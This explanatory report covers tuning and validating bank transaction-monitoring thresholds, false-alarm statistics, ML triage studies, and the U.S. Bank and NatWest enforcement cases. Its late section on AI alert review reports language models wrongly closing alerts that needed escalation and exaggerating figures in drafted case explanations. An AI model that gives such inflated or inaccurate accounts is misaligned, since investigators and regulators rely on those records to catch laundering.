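Above-the-line testing means reviewing a sample of alerts to see whether the threshold could be higher. Of the sampled alerts between 2.5 and 3.0, 5% were suspicious. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.0 would avoid 240 reviews a year but miss about 12 suspicious cases.

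Below-the-line testing means reviewing activity that raised no alert, to see whether the threshold should be lower. Investigators reviewed 200 cases between 2.0 and 2.5 and found 5 suspicious ones, which suggests about 15 in the whole band. Lowering the threshold to 2.0 would add 600 alerts a year, with about one suspicious case for every 40 extra alerts, compared with one in 11 at the first threshold.

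Deloitte warns that the wish to keep costs low can influence how people judge the extra alerts from a below-the-line test. The bank can guard against this by mixing samples from above and below the threshold, so that investigators don't know which side a case came from.

Suppose the bank decides that 15 more cases are worth 600 more alerts, and lowers the threshold to 2.0. It should record the old and new thresholds, how it drew the samples, what investigators found, how many cases it still expects to miss, and why it accepted that number. The compliance officer or a senior manager then approves the change. The bank must also consider reporting the suspicious cases it found below the old threshold, because it now knows about them.

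### A separate threshold for each peer group

The same bank has 500 event caterers, who deposit a lot of cash after a festival and very little in a quiet month. A threshold of 2.5 would flag 900 of their 6,000 caterer-months. Investigators review 200 of the 600 caterer-months between 2.5 and 4.0 and find one suspicious case, which suggests about three in all 600. They also review 100 of the 300 above 4.0 and find five, which suggests about 15 in all 300. The bank can therefore raise the caterers' threshold to 4.0 and spend the time it saves on the cafés.

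| Thresholds | Café alerts | Caterer alerts | All alerts | Estimated suspicious cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 for both groups | 400 | 900 | 1,300 | 54 |
| 2.0 for cafés, 4.0 for caterers | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 66 |

The number of alerts is the same, but the bank finds about 12 more suspicious cases, because a ratio of 2.2 is unusual for a café and ordinary for a caterer.

### What 300 clean cases can prove

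The bank still hasn't looked at any of the 20,000 café-months below 2.0. It picks 300 of them at random, and investigators find nothing suspicious. This doesn't prove that the other 19,700 are clean. If 1% of all the café-months below 2.0 were suspicious, each one in the sample would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 300 were clean would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A clean sample would then be a matter of luck, but luck of a kind that happens one time in 20. If the true share were higher than 1%, a clean sample would be less likely still. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the true share is no more than about 1%. There is a shortcut for samples in which nobody finds anything:

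highest plausible share ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases reviewed

| Clean cases reviewed | Highest plausible share | Suspicious cases there could be among 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

The café rule finds about 51 suspicious cases a year at its new threshold. That could be all of them, or only about a fifth if the rule misses another 200. The bank can't determine from a sample of 300 which is closer to the truth.

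The highest plausible share of suspicious cases hardly depends on how many cases the bank samples from. If the bank sampled 300 cases from 200,000 and found none suspicious, the share could still be 1%, or 2,000 cases.

Estimates based on only a few suspicious cases are also very uncertain. One case in a sample of 200 caterer-months gives an estimate of three in the band of 600, but at 95% confidence there could be as many as 16. The five café cases give an estimate of 15 in their band, but there could be as few as five. The bank expected separate thresholds to find 12 more cases, but they could find 11 fewer. It should review larger samples before relying on the change.

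The sample must also come from the activity that the bank wants to know about. The bank can use cases just below the threshold to decide whether to move it slightly, but it will learn little from them about a launderer who increases deposits so gradually that the ratio never exceeds 1.2.

### The Delft study of tuning at Rabobank

A bank that tests several possible thresholds needs a sample of cases for each, and investigators have to review every sampled case. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022) looks for ways to reach a good threshold with fewer reviews. It is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, with two supervisors from the Dutch bank Rabobank.

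To set a threshold, a bank can first choose a risk tolerance level, which is the largest share of missed cases it will accept among activity below the threshold, at a stated level of confidence. Analysts then review a random sample of activity below a candidate threshold. Depending on the result, the bank tries a higher or lower threshold until it finds the most suitable one that meets the tolerance.

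Vis compared several formulas for the uncertainty in a sample. The simpler ones are often inaccurate when a sample contains fewer than about five suspicious cases, and don't work when it contains none. Such samples are common in money laundering detection, so the thesis uses an exact formula. For a sample of 300 cases with none suspicious, it gives an upper limit of 1.2%, or 244 suspicious cases among 20,000, compared with 1% from the shortcut. The limit is higher because the exact formula allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range, while the shortcut allows 5% at one end.

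In the thesis, Vis tested five strategies for searching the candidate thresholds. One steps through the candidates in order. Another, bisection, tests the middle candidate, rules out half of the list and repeats this with the rest. With 20 candidates, bisection needs at most five samples. Vis used samples of 264 reviews, so bisection would take at most 1,320 reviews, compared with 5,280 for testing all 20 candidates. Vis also tried a strategy from research on gamblers who must choose between slot machines. It divides the reviews between the threshold that looks best so far and others that might turn out better.

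Vis tested the strategies on synthetic data for three schemes: splitting up cash deposits, making unusual profits from derivatives, and sending money to high-risk countries. Because the data were synthetic, Vis knew the right threshold in advance. Bisection needed the fewest reviews and ended close to the right threshold. Vis therefore recommended it but called for more experiments, preferably with real transactions.

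Bisection could have more trouble with real data than slower strategies would. It rules out half of the candidate thresholds based on one sample, so an unlucky first sample can send the search in the wrong direction. It also assumes that the share of suspicious cases below the threshold rises as the threshold does. This may not be true if criminals know roughly where the threshold is and keep well below it.

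### Uncertain labels, rare crimes and small groups

Synthetic data come with correct labels, but a bank labels a case suspicious only if an investigator thinks it is. If investigators recognise only half of the suspicious cases they see, 300 apparently clean cases are still consistent with a true share of 2%, or 400 cases among 20,000. Deloitte compares the problem with telling cats from dogs, where a genetic test could settle any doubt, but no such test exists for suspicious transactions.

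Errors in the labels can also reinforce themselves. Deloitte proposes training software on investigators' past decisions, and on how long they spent on each alert, to suppress the kinds of alert they routinely close. This would save a lot of work, but if investigators have been closing caterers' alerts too quickly, the software will learn to hide those alerts and nobody will discover the mistake. The bank should keep sending a random sample of suppressed alerts for review, and have a second investigator judge some of them without seeing the first decision.

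Rare crimes are hard to find by sampling, even with perfect labels. If one café-month in 5,000 involves terrorist financing, a sample of 300 has a 94% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the bank would need to review about 15,000 café-months. For crimes this rare, it has to rely more on known criminal methods and police information than on sampling.

Dividing customers into more groups leaves fewer reviews for testing each group's threshold. If the bank splits its cafés into 15 regions and divides 300 reviews equally, each region gets 20. Even if all 20 cases are clean, that result is compatible with a true share of suspicious cases of 14%. Lowering that figure to 1% in every region would take 300 clean reviews per region, or 4,500 in total. A separate threshold is worth having for groups that behave as differently as cafés and caterers, but probably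 not for cafés in neighbouring towns.

Rules also overlap, as Deloitte points out, so changing one can affect how well another works. Suppose one team raises the ratio rule's threshold for caterers because the turnover test catches the same cases, and another team loosens the turnover test because the ratio rule catches them. The bank will then miss cases that each team expected the other's rule to catch. Before approving a change, the bank should run all its rules together on past data and see which suspicious cases no longer raise any alert.

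### Who should decide how much to miss

Sampling can show that a bank may be missing up to 200 cases, but not whether that is acceptable. In principle, the bank could compare the cost of a miss with the cost of a review. If a review costs $50, the 600 extra café alerts cost $30,000 a year, or $2,000 for each suspicious case they find. Deloitte says that the cost of a miss is hard to estimate, partly because there is no fixed fine for one, and that the decision is usually subjective and informal. The bank pays for every review, but the victims of the crime bear much of the cost of a miss, so a bank that counts only its own costs will probably accept too many misses.

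The board or senior management are best placed to set the bank's tolerance for missed suspicious activity, because they answer for the legal risk and control the budget. They should set it before they see the test results, and make it stricter for more serious crimes. The compliance team can tell them how many reviews each level would require. The managers who have to clear the alerts shouldn't set the tolerance, because a higher threshold gives them fewer alerts to clear. The FFIEC expects a bank to have enough staff for its risks and transaction volume, so the bank should set the tolerance first and then hire the people it needs.

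If a bank sets alert thresholds to match the number of alerts its staff can review, it will get about the same number of alerts whether crime doubles or halves.

### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, did this for years. Its parent company accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* describing the practice as part of a 2018 deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend criminal charges while a company meets certain conditions.

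One of the bank's monitoring tools, the Security Blanket, scored every transaction each month for how unusual it was for that customer. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set the system to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of investigating every transaction that scored above a threshold. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. A bank that compares customers with their own normal behaviour can therefore still miss a great deal if it decides in advance how many unusual transactions to examine.

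The bank also had 22 monitoring rules and capped the six that produced the most alerts. In June 2013, its report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that the system also suppressed new alerts, however suspicious the activity looked, if the account had triggered an alert under one of the rules in the past 90 days. A review of three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that deserved attention.

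The bank knew from its below-the-line tests that it was missing suspicious activity. By October 2009, it had tested 47 cases that fell less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 of them, or 36%, led to suspicious activity reports. An internal memo incorrectly gave the rate as 26%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests put the average rates for four rules over the previous year at between 30% and 80%. In the café example, a rate of 2.5% was enough to lower the threshold.

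Members of the bank's tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds too, but they had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In 2012, the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators. It stopped the tests that April. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. This was a pretext, and the small analysis behind it had found that fewer than half did.

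A new anti-money-laundering officer soon ordered an end to the Security Blanket limit. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, but it chose them to produce about 500 alerts a month, as before. Anyone judging a monitoring system should therefore ask how the bank chose its thresholds, because they can limit the number of alerts just as a cap does.

The bank later re-examined several six-month periods without the restrictions. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the reports to suppressed alerts, and the rest to money transfers the bank had not monitored and to high-risk customers. Only about 9% of the new alerts led to reports, far below the rates in the bank's own tests, probably partly because the tests covered only cases just below the threshold. The test results were good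 evidence that the thresholds were too high, but would have greatly overstated the total number of missed cases.

The penalties came to $613 million, according to *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. They also covered other failures, such as late reports on a customer who ran an illegal lending business. By the time it settled, the bank had 228 anti-money-laundering staff whose work included investigating alerts.

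### Independent validation

Independent validation means having people who neither built nor run a monitoring system check whether it works as intended. FFIEC expects validation to cover the system's programming and effectiveness, and whether managers follow their own policies. For the café rule, a validator could recalculate the alerts from the original payment records, confirm that every cash deposit reaches the software, enter invented cases that should raise alerts, and have other investigators review part of the sample again.

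In 2008 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), U.S. Bank's main regulator, recommended that the bank have its monitoring software validated. In 2010 the OCC found that the person who had done a validation was not independent. In 2013 the employee who managed the software was still writing the validation and asking a colleague to sign it. The employee assured the colleague that signing did not mean claiming to have validated anything, and said that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

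New York has made testing a legal requirement for the banks, check cashers and money transmitters that it charters or licenses. Part 504 of its financial regulations took effect in January 2017. Under it, these institutions must:

- test their monitoring systems before and after introducing them;
- document their thresholds and assumptions in a form that is easy to understand;
- keep checking whether the thresholds are still relevant;
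- provide the necessary money and qualified staff;
- have the board or a senior officer confirm compliance by 15 April each year.

The draft of the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* prohibited an institution from changing its monitoring programme on the grounds that it lacked the resources to review the alerts. The department removed this ban from the final version, which instead requires an institution that finds a serious weakness to document it and its plans to fix it. The funding requirement offers some protection, but the draft would have forbidden what U.S. Bank did, although it would not have bound U.S. Bank because the bank has a national charter.

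### US model-risk guidance in late 2026

US banks used to rely on federal guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models when they validated their models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance and withdrew the statement on 17 April 2026. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

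The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. An isolation forest is therefore a model, but a $10,000 limit is not. A limit of three standard deviations is harder to classify, because the arithmetic is simple but the cut-off comes from statistical theory. The consultancy Stout advises banks to review which of their monitoring systems still count as models, since basic alert thresholds may not.

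For systems that do count, a validator should examine the design, compare the results with what happened, and check that the bank monitors performance over time. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing to get things changed, so a colleague's signature on a document written by the system's manager would not qualify.

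Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. Even if a bank classifies its thresholds as simple rules, the FFIEC expects it to test them periodically and have the monitoring system independently validated. US law separately requires independent testing of the whole anti-money-laundering programme.

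The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. According to Newsroom America, the OCC issued a framework in November for examiners who review banks' use of AI, but described it as a resource for them, not new expectations for banks.

Enforcement may become more lenient. FinCEN (2026) has proposed that, once a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The consultancy K2 Integrity says the proposal would keep independent testing as one of the programme's four required parts. If FinCEN adopts it, a bank that tests its thresholds honestly and gets one wrong will face less risk of enforcement, but a bank that stops testing because it can't afford to act on the results could still be penalised.

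## Measuring false alarms

Investigators close most alerts without reporting anything, and their time is expensive. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) cites an estimate by a specialist at a monitoring software company that handling an alert accounts for more than 90% of its cost. Banks therefore watch their "false positive rate" closely, but the term refers to two different quantities.

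In statistics, the false positive rate is the fraction of innocent customers or transactions that a test flags. The false alarm share is the fraction of alerts that turn out to be false. Redhead reports that the industry uses "false positive rate" for the proportion of alerts that investigators find neither unusual nor suspicious, which is a false alarm share. If a software company promises a bank with a million customers a false positive rate of 5%, the bank should ask what the 5% is a fraction of. The product would be superb if only 5% of its alerts were false, but if it flagged 5% of innocent customers, the bank would have to investigate about 50,000 of them.

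### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. A test catches half of the launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Launderers | Innocent customers | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 9,990 | 10,490 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 989,010 | 989,510 |

The test is right about 99% of innocent customers, yet 95% of its alerts are false. There are 999 innocent customers for every launderer, so even a small error among the innocent produces far more alerts than the launderers do. Statisticians call the proportion of launderers the base rate, and it matters as much as the quality of the test:

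false alerts per true alert = (innocent customers ÷ launderers) × (false positive rate ÷ share of launderers caught)

Here that is 999 × (0.01 ÷ 0.5), or about 20. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,990 | 95% |
| False positive rate halved to 0.5% | 500 | 4,995 | 91% |
| Test catches every launderer | 1,000 | 9,990 | 91% |
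| False positive rate cut to 0.05% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Only 100 customers launder money | 50 | 9,999 | 99.5% |

Halving the false positive rate lowers the share of alerts that are false by only four points, but it saves investigators 4,995 reviews, nearly half their work. A bank that looked only at the share would see little benefit, so it should also track the number of false alerts.

A bank can estimate its false positive rate fairly well by dividing false alerts by all customers, because nearly all customers are innocent. It can't observe the share of launderers it catches, and can estimate that share only roughly by sampling below the threshold. This makes it dangerous to target only the share of alerts that are false. A bank can usually lower that figure by raising every threshold until only the most blatant cases trigger alerts, but the figure doesn't include the launderers it then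 misses.

The same test produces a much smaller share of false alarms where crime is more common. If the bank could pick out 20,000 customers who include 500 of the launderers, the test would raise 250 true alerts and 195 false ones, a false alarm share of 44%. This may be why alerts from staff lead to a report more often than alerts from software. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of staff alerts do so, compared with 2% to 10% of software alerts, because staff check whether something makes sense before they raise an alert.

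### Ten tests instead of one

If customers' activity follows a bell curve, a limit three standard deviations above the mean flags about 1,350 of every million customers whose behaviour is normal. If a bank runs ten such tests on unrelated figures, it gets about 13,500 false alerts per million of these customers. Running the ten tests monthly would produce about 162,000 a year. Payment data usually have a longer tail than a bell curve, so the real number would be higher.

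Customer-specific limits also produce false alarms. They stop the bank from flagging the same wholesaler every month for its usual activity, but each new test is another chance to flag an ordinary customer who has an unusual month.

In practice the tests overlap. One large cash deposit can exceed the limits for amount, cash share and monthly total, and the bank can combine the three alerts into one case. The bank could also raise the cut-off for each test to about 3.6 standard deviations, which would bring the total for the ten tests back to 1,350 false alerts. But the wholesaler in the earlier example, whose deposits have a standard deviation of $20,000, could then add roughly $13,000 more criminal cash to an average month. The bank could instead raise an alert only when a customer exceeds the cut-off on at least two tests. With ten unrelated tests, that would flag only about 80 normal customers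 in a million, but it would also miss a launderer whose activity is unusual in just one respect.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Articles about money laundering routinely say, often secondhand, that 95% or even 98% of alerts are false. The oldest published estimate that Redhead collected is from a September 2010 paper by the consultancy PwC, and the others are from EY, Bain and McKinsey between 2018 and 2020. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, on the blog of the software company DataVisor, credits PwC with a range of 90% to 95%, probably from the 2010 paper. Sudan's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* credits a figure of 95% to Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. *State Of False Positives In AML Screening* (Rees, 2026) gives 85% to 95% and cites only "regulatory guidance and industry data".

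Researchers have repeated the claim too. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, give a range of 95% to 98% and attribute it to Lannoo and Parlour (2021), *Anti Money Laundering in the EU*, a task force report from the think tank CEPS. That is a policy report, not a measurement of alerts, and it says this area of policy "stands out for the lack of underlying data". Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98% of alarms "can be" false, which describes bad cases rather than an average.

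Many of the people who quote the figure sell a remedy for it, so it deserves some suspicion. Other evidence suggests that it is plausible for conventional rules at a large bank:

- Redhead interviewed 63 people in 2020. The estimates they quoted most often were that 80% to 90% of alerts are false and that 2% to 10% lead to a report.
- Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts in the bank data that Eddin and colleagues studied were suspicious, so over 97% were false alarms.
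- When U.S. Bank re-examined activity without its alert caps, about 91% of the new alerts led to no report.
- A PwC consultant told Emerj about a bank with 10,000 alerts a month, over 99% of them false. At 20 to 30 minutes each, they took between 3,300 and 5,000 hours a month.

The false alarm share varies widely by type of business. In the EY survey, 14% of retail banking alerts led to a report, compared with 5% for corporate banking, 1% for wealth management and 0.2% for capital markets. A single average for a bank with all four businesses would hide these differences. OCBC's old rules for finding money mules had a false alarm share of only 39%. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that a 95% false alarm share is normal for its own system, or that it proves the system is broken.

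The figure also depends on how a false alarm is defined. An investigator may find an alert unusual but not suspicious enough to report. Redhead's definition doesn't count this alert as false, but Eddin and colleagues' does. If 85% of a bank's alerts are neither unusual nor suspicious and 5% lead to a report, the bank could truthfully give its false alarm share as 85% or 95%. According to AML Intelligence, Mijs, speaking for the European Banking Federation, said that 90% of suspicious activity reports were "so-called false positives". This is even further from the usual meaning, because banks file reports only after investigators have closed most of the alerts.

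### What counts as a true alert

In most studies, an alert counts as "true" if it led the bank to file a suspicious activity report, even if no crime was proved. Banks have a legal incentive to file when in doubt, so some of these alerts may not involve a crime.

Authorities make little immediate use of most reports. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that only 10% were likely to have immediate investigative value. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study put the share at 1% to 2%. If 10,000 alerts lead to 500 reports, about 50 would be useful by Europol's estimate and 5 to 10 by the officials'. In Finland, banks reported more than 10,000 suspicious transactions in 2019, but very few led to a criminal investigation or charges, according to Finance Finland, the industry's trade association.

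These numbers don't prove that the other reports were wrong, because authorities keep many of them for later and some lack the staff to follow up good ones. The bank rarely finds out whether a report was right. In card fraud, the victim phones the bank, but as one specialist told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card". An investigator who closes an alert on a real launderer will probably never learn of the mistake, and the alert will stay in the records as a false alarm.

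Most published gains in accuracy are therefore gains in predicting investigators' decisions. This is useful to a bank that wants to save investigators' time, but a model that copies their mistakes will also score well for it.

### Better baselines or better sorting

A bank can reduce false alarms by changing what triggers an alert, for example by replacing a uniform limit with individual ones. Or it can leave its rules alone and train a model to sort the alerts they raise, which researchers call triage. Triage can save a lot of work, but it can't find launderers the rules missed, which better baselines can do, at least in principle. Redhead argues that banks get so many false alarms because they mostly search for patterns of crime, which they don't know well, rather than for departures from a customer's expected behaviour, which are easier to recognise. The argument is reasonable, but Redhead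 doesn't test it on data, and a departure that a bank correctly identifies may have nothing to do with crime.

Much of the early evidence concerns triage or similar scoring. In 2020, Jullum and colleagues published a study at the Norwegian bank DNB. Eddin and colleagues report that the study's machine-learning model reached an AUC of 82%. This means the model would score a random suspicious case above a random innocent one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A bank can't work out from an AUC alone how many false alerts it would avoid, because that depends on the score at which it stops reviewing.

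Eddin and colleagues' own study a year later came closer to answering this. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a Portuguese software company. They used about half a million transfers, involving 400,000 accounts, that an unnamed bank's rules had flagged over roughly a year. For each account, they calculated about 400 figures from its transfers, including totals, averages and counts over periods from one day to two months, and comparisons between short and long periods. They kept the 100 or so most useful, trained 50 models on the older data, and tested the best one on the most recent 30%.

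The researchers set the model to keep 20% of the false alerts and discard the rest, which they call a false positive rate of 20%. This rate isn't comparable with the 95% to 98% they quote for existing systems, because the 20% is a fraction of the innocent accounts that the rules had already flagged, while the 95% to 98% is a fraction of alerts. The next table applies their results to 10,000 alerts, of which 3% are true.

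| Method | True alerts kept | False alerts left | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 300 | 9,700 | 97% |
| Triage with account histories | About 240 | 1,940 | 89% |
| Triage with histories and counts of counterparties | About 275 | 1,940 | 88% |

Counting the counterparties of both an account and the accounts it deals with raised the share of true alerts kept by 11.6 percentage points, to over 90%. Adding each account's closeness to known suspicious accounts brought the total gain to 15.5 points, but only if the bank learned immediately which accounts were suspicious. With a seven-day delay to allow for investigation, adding closeness no longer improved on the counts alone.

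Cutting false alerts by 80% saves a lot of work, even though seven out of eight remaining alerts are still false. But it also loses about 25 reports for every 10,000 alerts. A bank that discarded alerts this way would ignore suspicious activity that its own rules had flagged, much as U.S. Bank did when it suppressed repeat alerts. Eddin and colleagues mention the safer option of using the scores to decide which alerts to review first. This delays the doubtful alerts without discarding them, but it saves less work.

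The study doesn't show how much the account histories contributed, because the published comparisons start from a model that already used them. That model was also trained on past investigations. The gain comes from using all of this information to sort alerts, not from giving each customer a separate threshold.

### More recent results

Some large banks have replaced rules with machine learning, although *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) still described this change as more of an aspiration than a reality. At OCBC, replacing the old rules with the model that Zhang and colleagues describe cut false alerts from about 82 a month to about 33, while the number of confirmed mules more than doubled. Triage could not have done as well, because the new model also found mules that the old rules had missed.

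Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI* product page similarly claims that HSBC measured a reduction of over 60% in false positives and found nearly two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity. If a bank started with 500 true alerts and 9,500 false ones, these changes would leave it with 3,800 false alerts and between 1,000 and 2,000 true ones, reducing the share of false alerts from 95% to between 66% and 79%. The page is an advertisement and doesn't separate the effect of individual baselines from that of the rest of the system.

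| Source | What changed | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddin and colleagues | A model sorts the alerts that rules raise | 80% fewer false alerts, over 90% of true ones kept | Learning from past reports, links between accounts |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model replaces rules at OCBC | About 60% fewer false alerts, twice as many confirmed mules | Learning from known mules, combining 280 inputs |
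| Google Cloud | A bank adopts a commercial AI system | Over 60% fewer false alerts, two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity | Any part of the system |
| Nahimana and Gaba | A model loses its measures of recent account activity | Finds 2.3% of laundering instead of 3.8%, at about the same accuracy | Simulated data, loss of counterparty counts |

Nahimana and Gaba's experiment comes closest to isolating the value of an account's own history, because nothing else about the model changed. It supports using customer-specific information, but it tested a learned score rather than a threshold.

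None of these studies compares individual limits with a uniform limit on the same customers. This gap is serious because banks with simple rules face that choice. A large bank could run the comparison with records it already has. It would set both kinds of limit so that each would have raised 1,000 alerts last year, mix the two sets, and have investigators review them without knowing which limit had raised which alert. The better limit would be the one that found more suspicious cases for the same amount of work. If each review cost $50, the test would cost about $100,000. Even 2,000 reviews might not give a clear answer. If the uniform limit found 40 suspicious cases and the individual limits found 60, the difference would barely be statistically significant.

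### Handing alert review to AI

If most of an alert's cost is the investigator's time, a bank could also save money by keeping its false alarms and having AI review them. Bretton AI, which sells such a service, released L1 AML Bench, a benchmark that tests how well general-purpose models do the first review of an alert. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reported the results on 3 December. Bretton tested 14 models on 79 cases. To pass a case, a model had to both decide correctly whether to escalate it to a more senior investigator and write an accurate record that would stand up to scrutiny.

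| Model | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |

With only 79 cases, differences of a few points between models mean little, and the failures are more informative. Every model failed 24 of the cases, and the average pass rate was only 13% when a case involved ten or more counterparties. Models matched the human analysts' decision in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. For 11 of the 14 models, errors of judgement caused at least 70% of the wrong decisions. These models often identified the warning signs but still reached the wrong conclusion, so cleaner data would not be enough to fix the problem.

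The 65% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cases deserved escalation. In a real queue where 95% of alerts are false, software that closed every alert would agree with good analysts 95% of the time but miss every case that needed escalation. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity, which matters more than the agreement rate. A senior investigator can correct a needless escalation in a second review, but a wrongly closed alert gets no second review and has a plausible explanation on file.

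Bretton has a commercial interest in these results, since a bank that thinks general-purpose models do badly has more reason to buy a specialised product. Randall also gives no pass rate for human investigators held to the same documentation standard, who would probably fail some cases. But the results are a good reason not to let a general-purpose model close alerts by itself.

Research on sanctions screening, which compares customers' names with official lists of people whom banks may not serve, supports a similar conclusion. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), a researcher at a participation bank tested language models that a bank can run on its own computers. The models left far less work for senior reviewers than a fixed rule applying the same policy, and usually gave correct reasons. But they cleared about 2% of the listed people whom the rule had escalated,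 and different models made different kinds of mistakes. The models passed the study's preset safety test only because of an error in the data, which the researcher discovered by running the simple rule for comparison. The researcher concluded that people need to review a model's decisions to dismiss alerts, not its decisions to escalate them.

AI may be more useful for preparing a case than for deciding it. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues had three language models explain 20 alerts on confirmed mules, and independent evaluators scored the explanations without knowing which model had written them. One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, took about six seconds per alert and scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but only 2.9 for completeness. One of the models' most common errors was exaggerating how much a figure had contributed to the alert, sometimes by a factor of ten. Because all 20 customers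 were mules, the test couldn't show whether a model would also write a convincing case against an innocent customer.

A bank can make such drafts easier to check. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose that the model cite a record for each claim and list contrary and missing evidence separately from the evidence that supports its recommendation. They also change a detail in the case to see whether the recommendation and its reasons change sensibly. Suppose a model recommends escalating a café because its cash deposits have tripled. If the model still recommends escalation when given the same file with normal deposits, the increase was not the real reason for its recommendation.

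Some companies already let AI do most of the work of reviewing alerts. Bretton AI says that Meso, a payment company for digital assets, cut the number of false positives its staff handled by 95% after adopting Bretton's software. This figure measures how much work moved from people to software, not whether the software closed the right alerts. To check that, a company would have to review a sample of the closed alerts, just as banks sample activity below a threshold.

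## Keeping baselines current, and what went wrong at NatWest

When an investigator wrongly closes an alert, the activity usually stays in the account's history and raises the average that the software uses the next month, so more of the same activity is less likely to trigger an alert. The bank can't freeze every baseline, because honest customers' behaviour changes too. It has to allow for drift (a change over time in behaviour or data that makes a baseline or threshold out of date) without treating crime as normal.

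NatWest, a large British bank, failed to do this with Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford. In 2021 it pleaded guilty to three offences and became the first bank convicted under the Money Laundering Regulations 2007. *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021) gives the judge's detailed account of the case, based on facts that the bank and the FCA had agreed.

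### What NatWest expected

Fowler Oldfield opened its account in November 2011. NatWest had first refused the application because of the risks of the trade, but approved it after the relationship manager, the employee who dealt with the customer, resubmitted it with more information.

According to the bank's file, the company would get cash from Travelex, a foreign exchange business, buy gold with it, and sell the gold to a buyer it had already found, all on the same day. The buyer would pay by electronic transfer. The declared baseline was £15 million of sales a year, with no cash passing through NatWest. The bank rated the company high risk and told the relationship manager to check after six months that the account was operating as expected. No document shows whether the check took place.

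Part of this baseline was out of date within weeks. By 7 December 2011 the company had replaced Travelex with the security firm G4S, and it was soon withdrawing cash from NatWest regularly. Between January 2012 and early November 2013, it received more than £36 million by electronic payment, withdrew more than £25 million in cash and deposited about £170,000 in cash. The electronic payments averaged about £20 million a year, not far above the forecast. The company also still appeared to buy gold with cash and sell it for electronic payment.

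In November 2013 the cash began to flow the other way, with Fowler Oldfield depositing cash and sending transfers to gold suppliers. At its peak it deposited up to £1.8 million in cash a day. Over the whole relationship it deposited about £365 million, of which about £264 million was cash. O'Donoghue's *UK jails two men over £266m gold money laundering scheme* reports the police account that couriers brought bags of criminal cash to the company from across the country, and that the company banked it, bought gold grain and shipped the gold to Dubai under fake invoices.

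The change was clear only if the bank looked at deposits and withdrawals separately. Withdrawals had averaged about £1.1 million a month, so a test on deposits and withdrawals combined might not have raised an alert over the first £148,760 of monthly deposits.

### Cash that the software read as cheques

NatWest's monitoring software recorded cash as cheques when customers paid it in through the bank's cash centres, so the rules for cash were not applied to these deposits. For most of the relationship the software had no rules for cheques, and NatWest sometimes switched off the ones it had, for example because they raised too many alerts. According to the FCA's *NatWest fined £264.8 million for anti-money laundering failures*, the recording error affected many customers. Correcting it would not have been enough from June 2014 to September 2015, when the software had no rules specific to cash.

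One system-wide rule did cover the misread deposits. NatWest called it the Security Blanket, the same name as U.S. Bank's tool, which may mean both came from the same supplier. It compared each account's activity with a profile of past activity across all accounts in the system. Because the rule gave more weight to cash than to cheques, the misreading made Fowler Oldfield's deposits look less unusual than they were. The rule also ignored the customer's risk rating.

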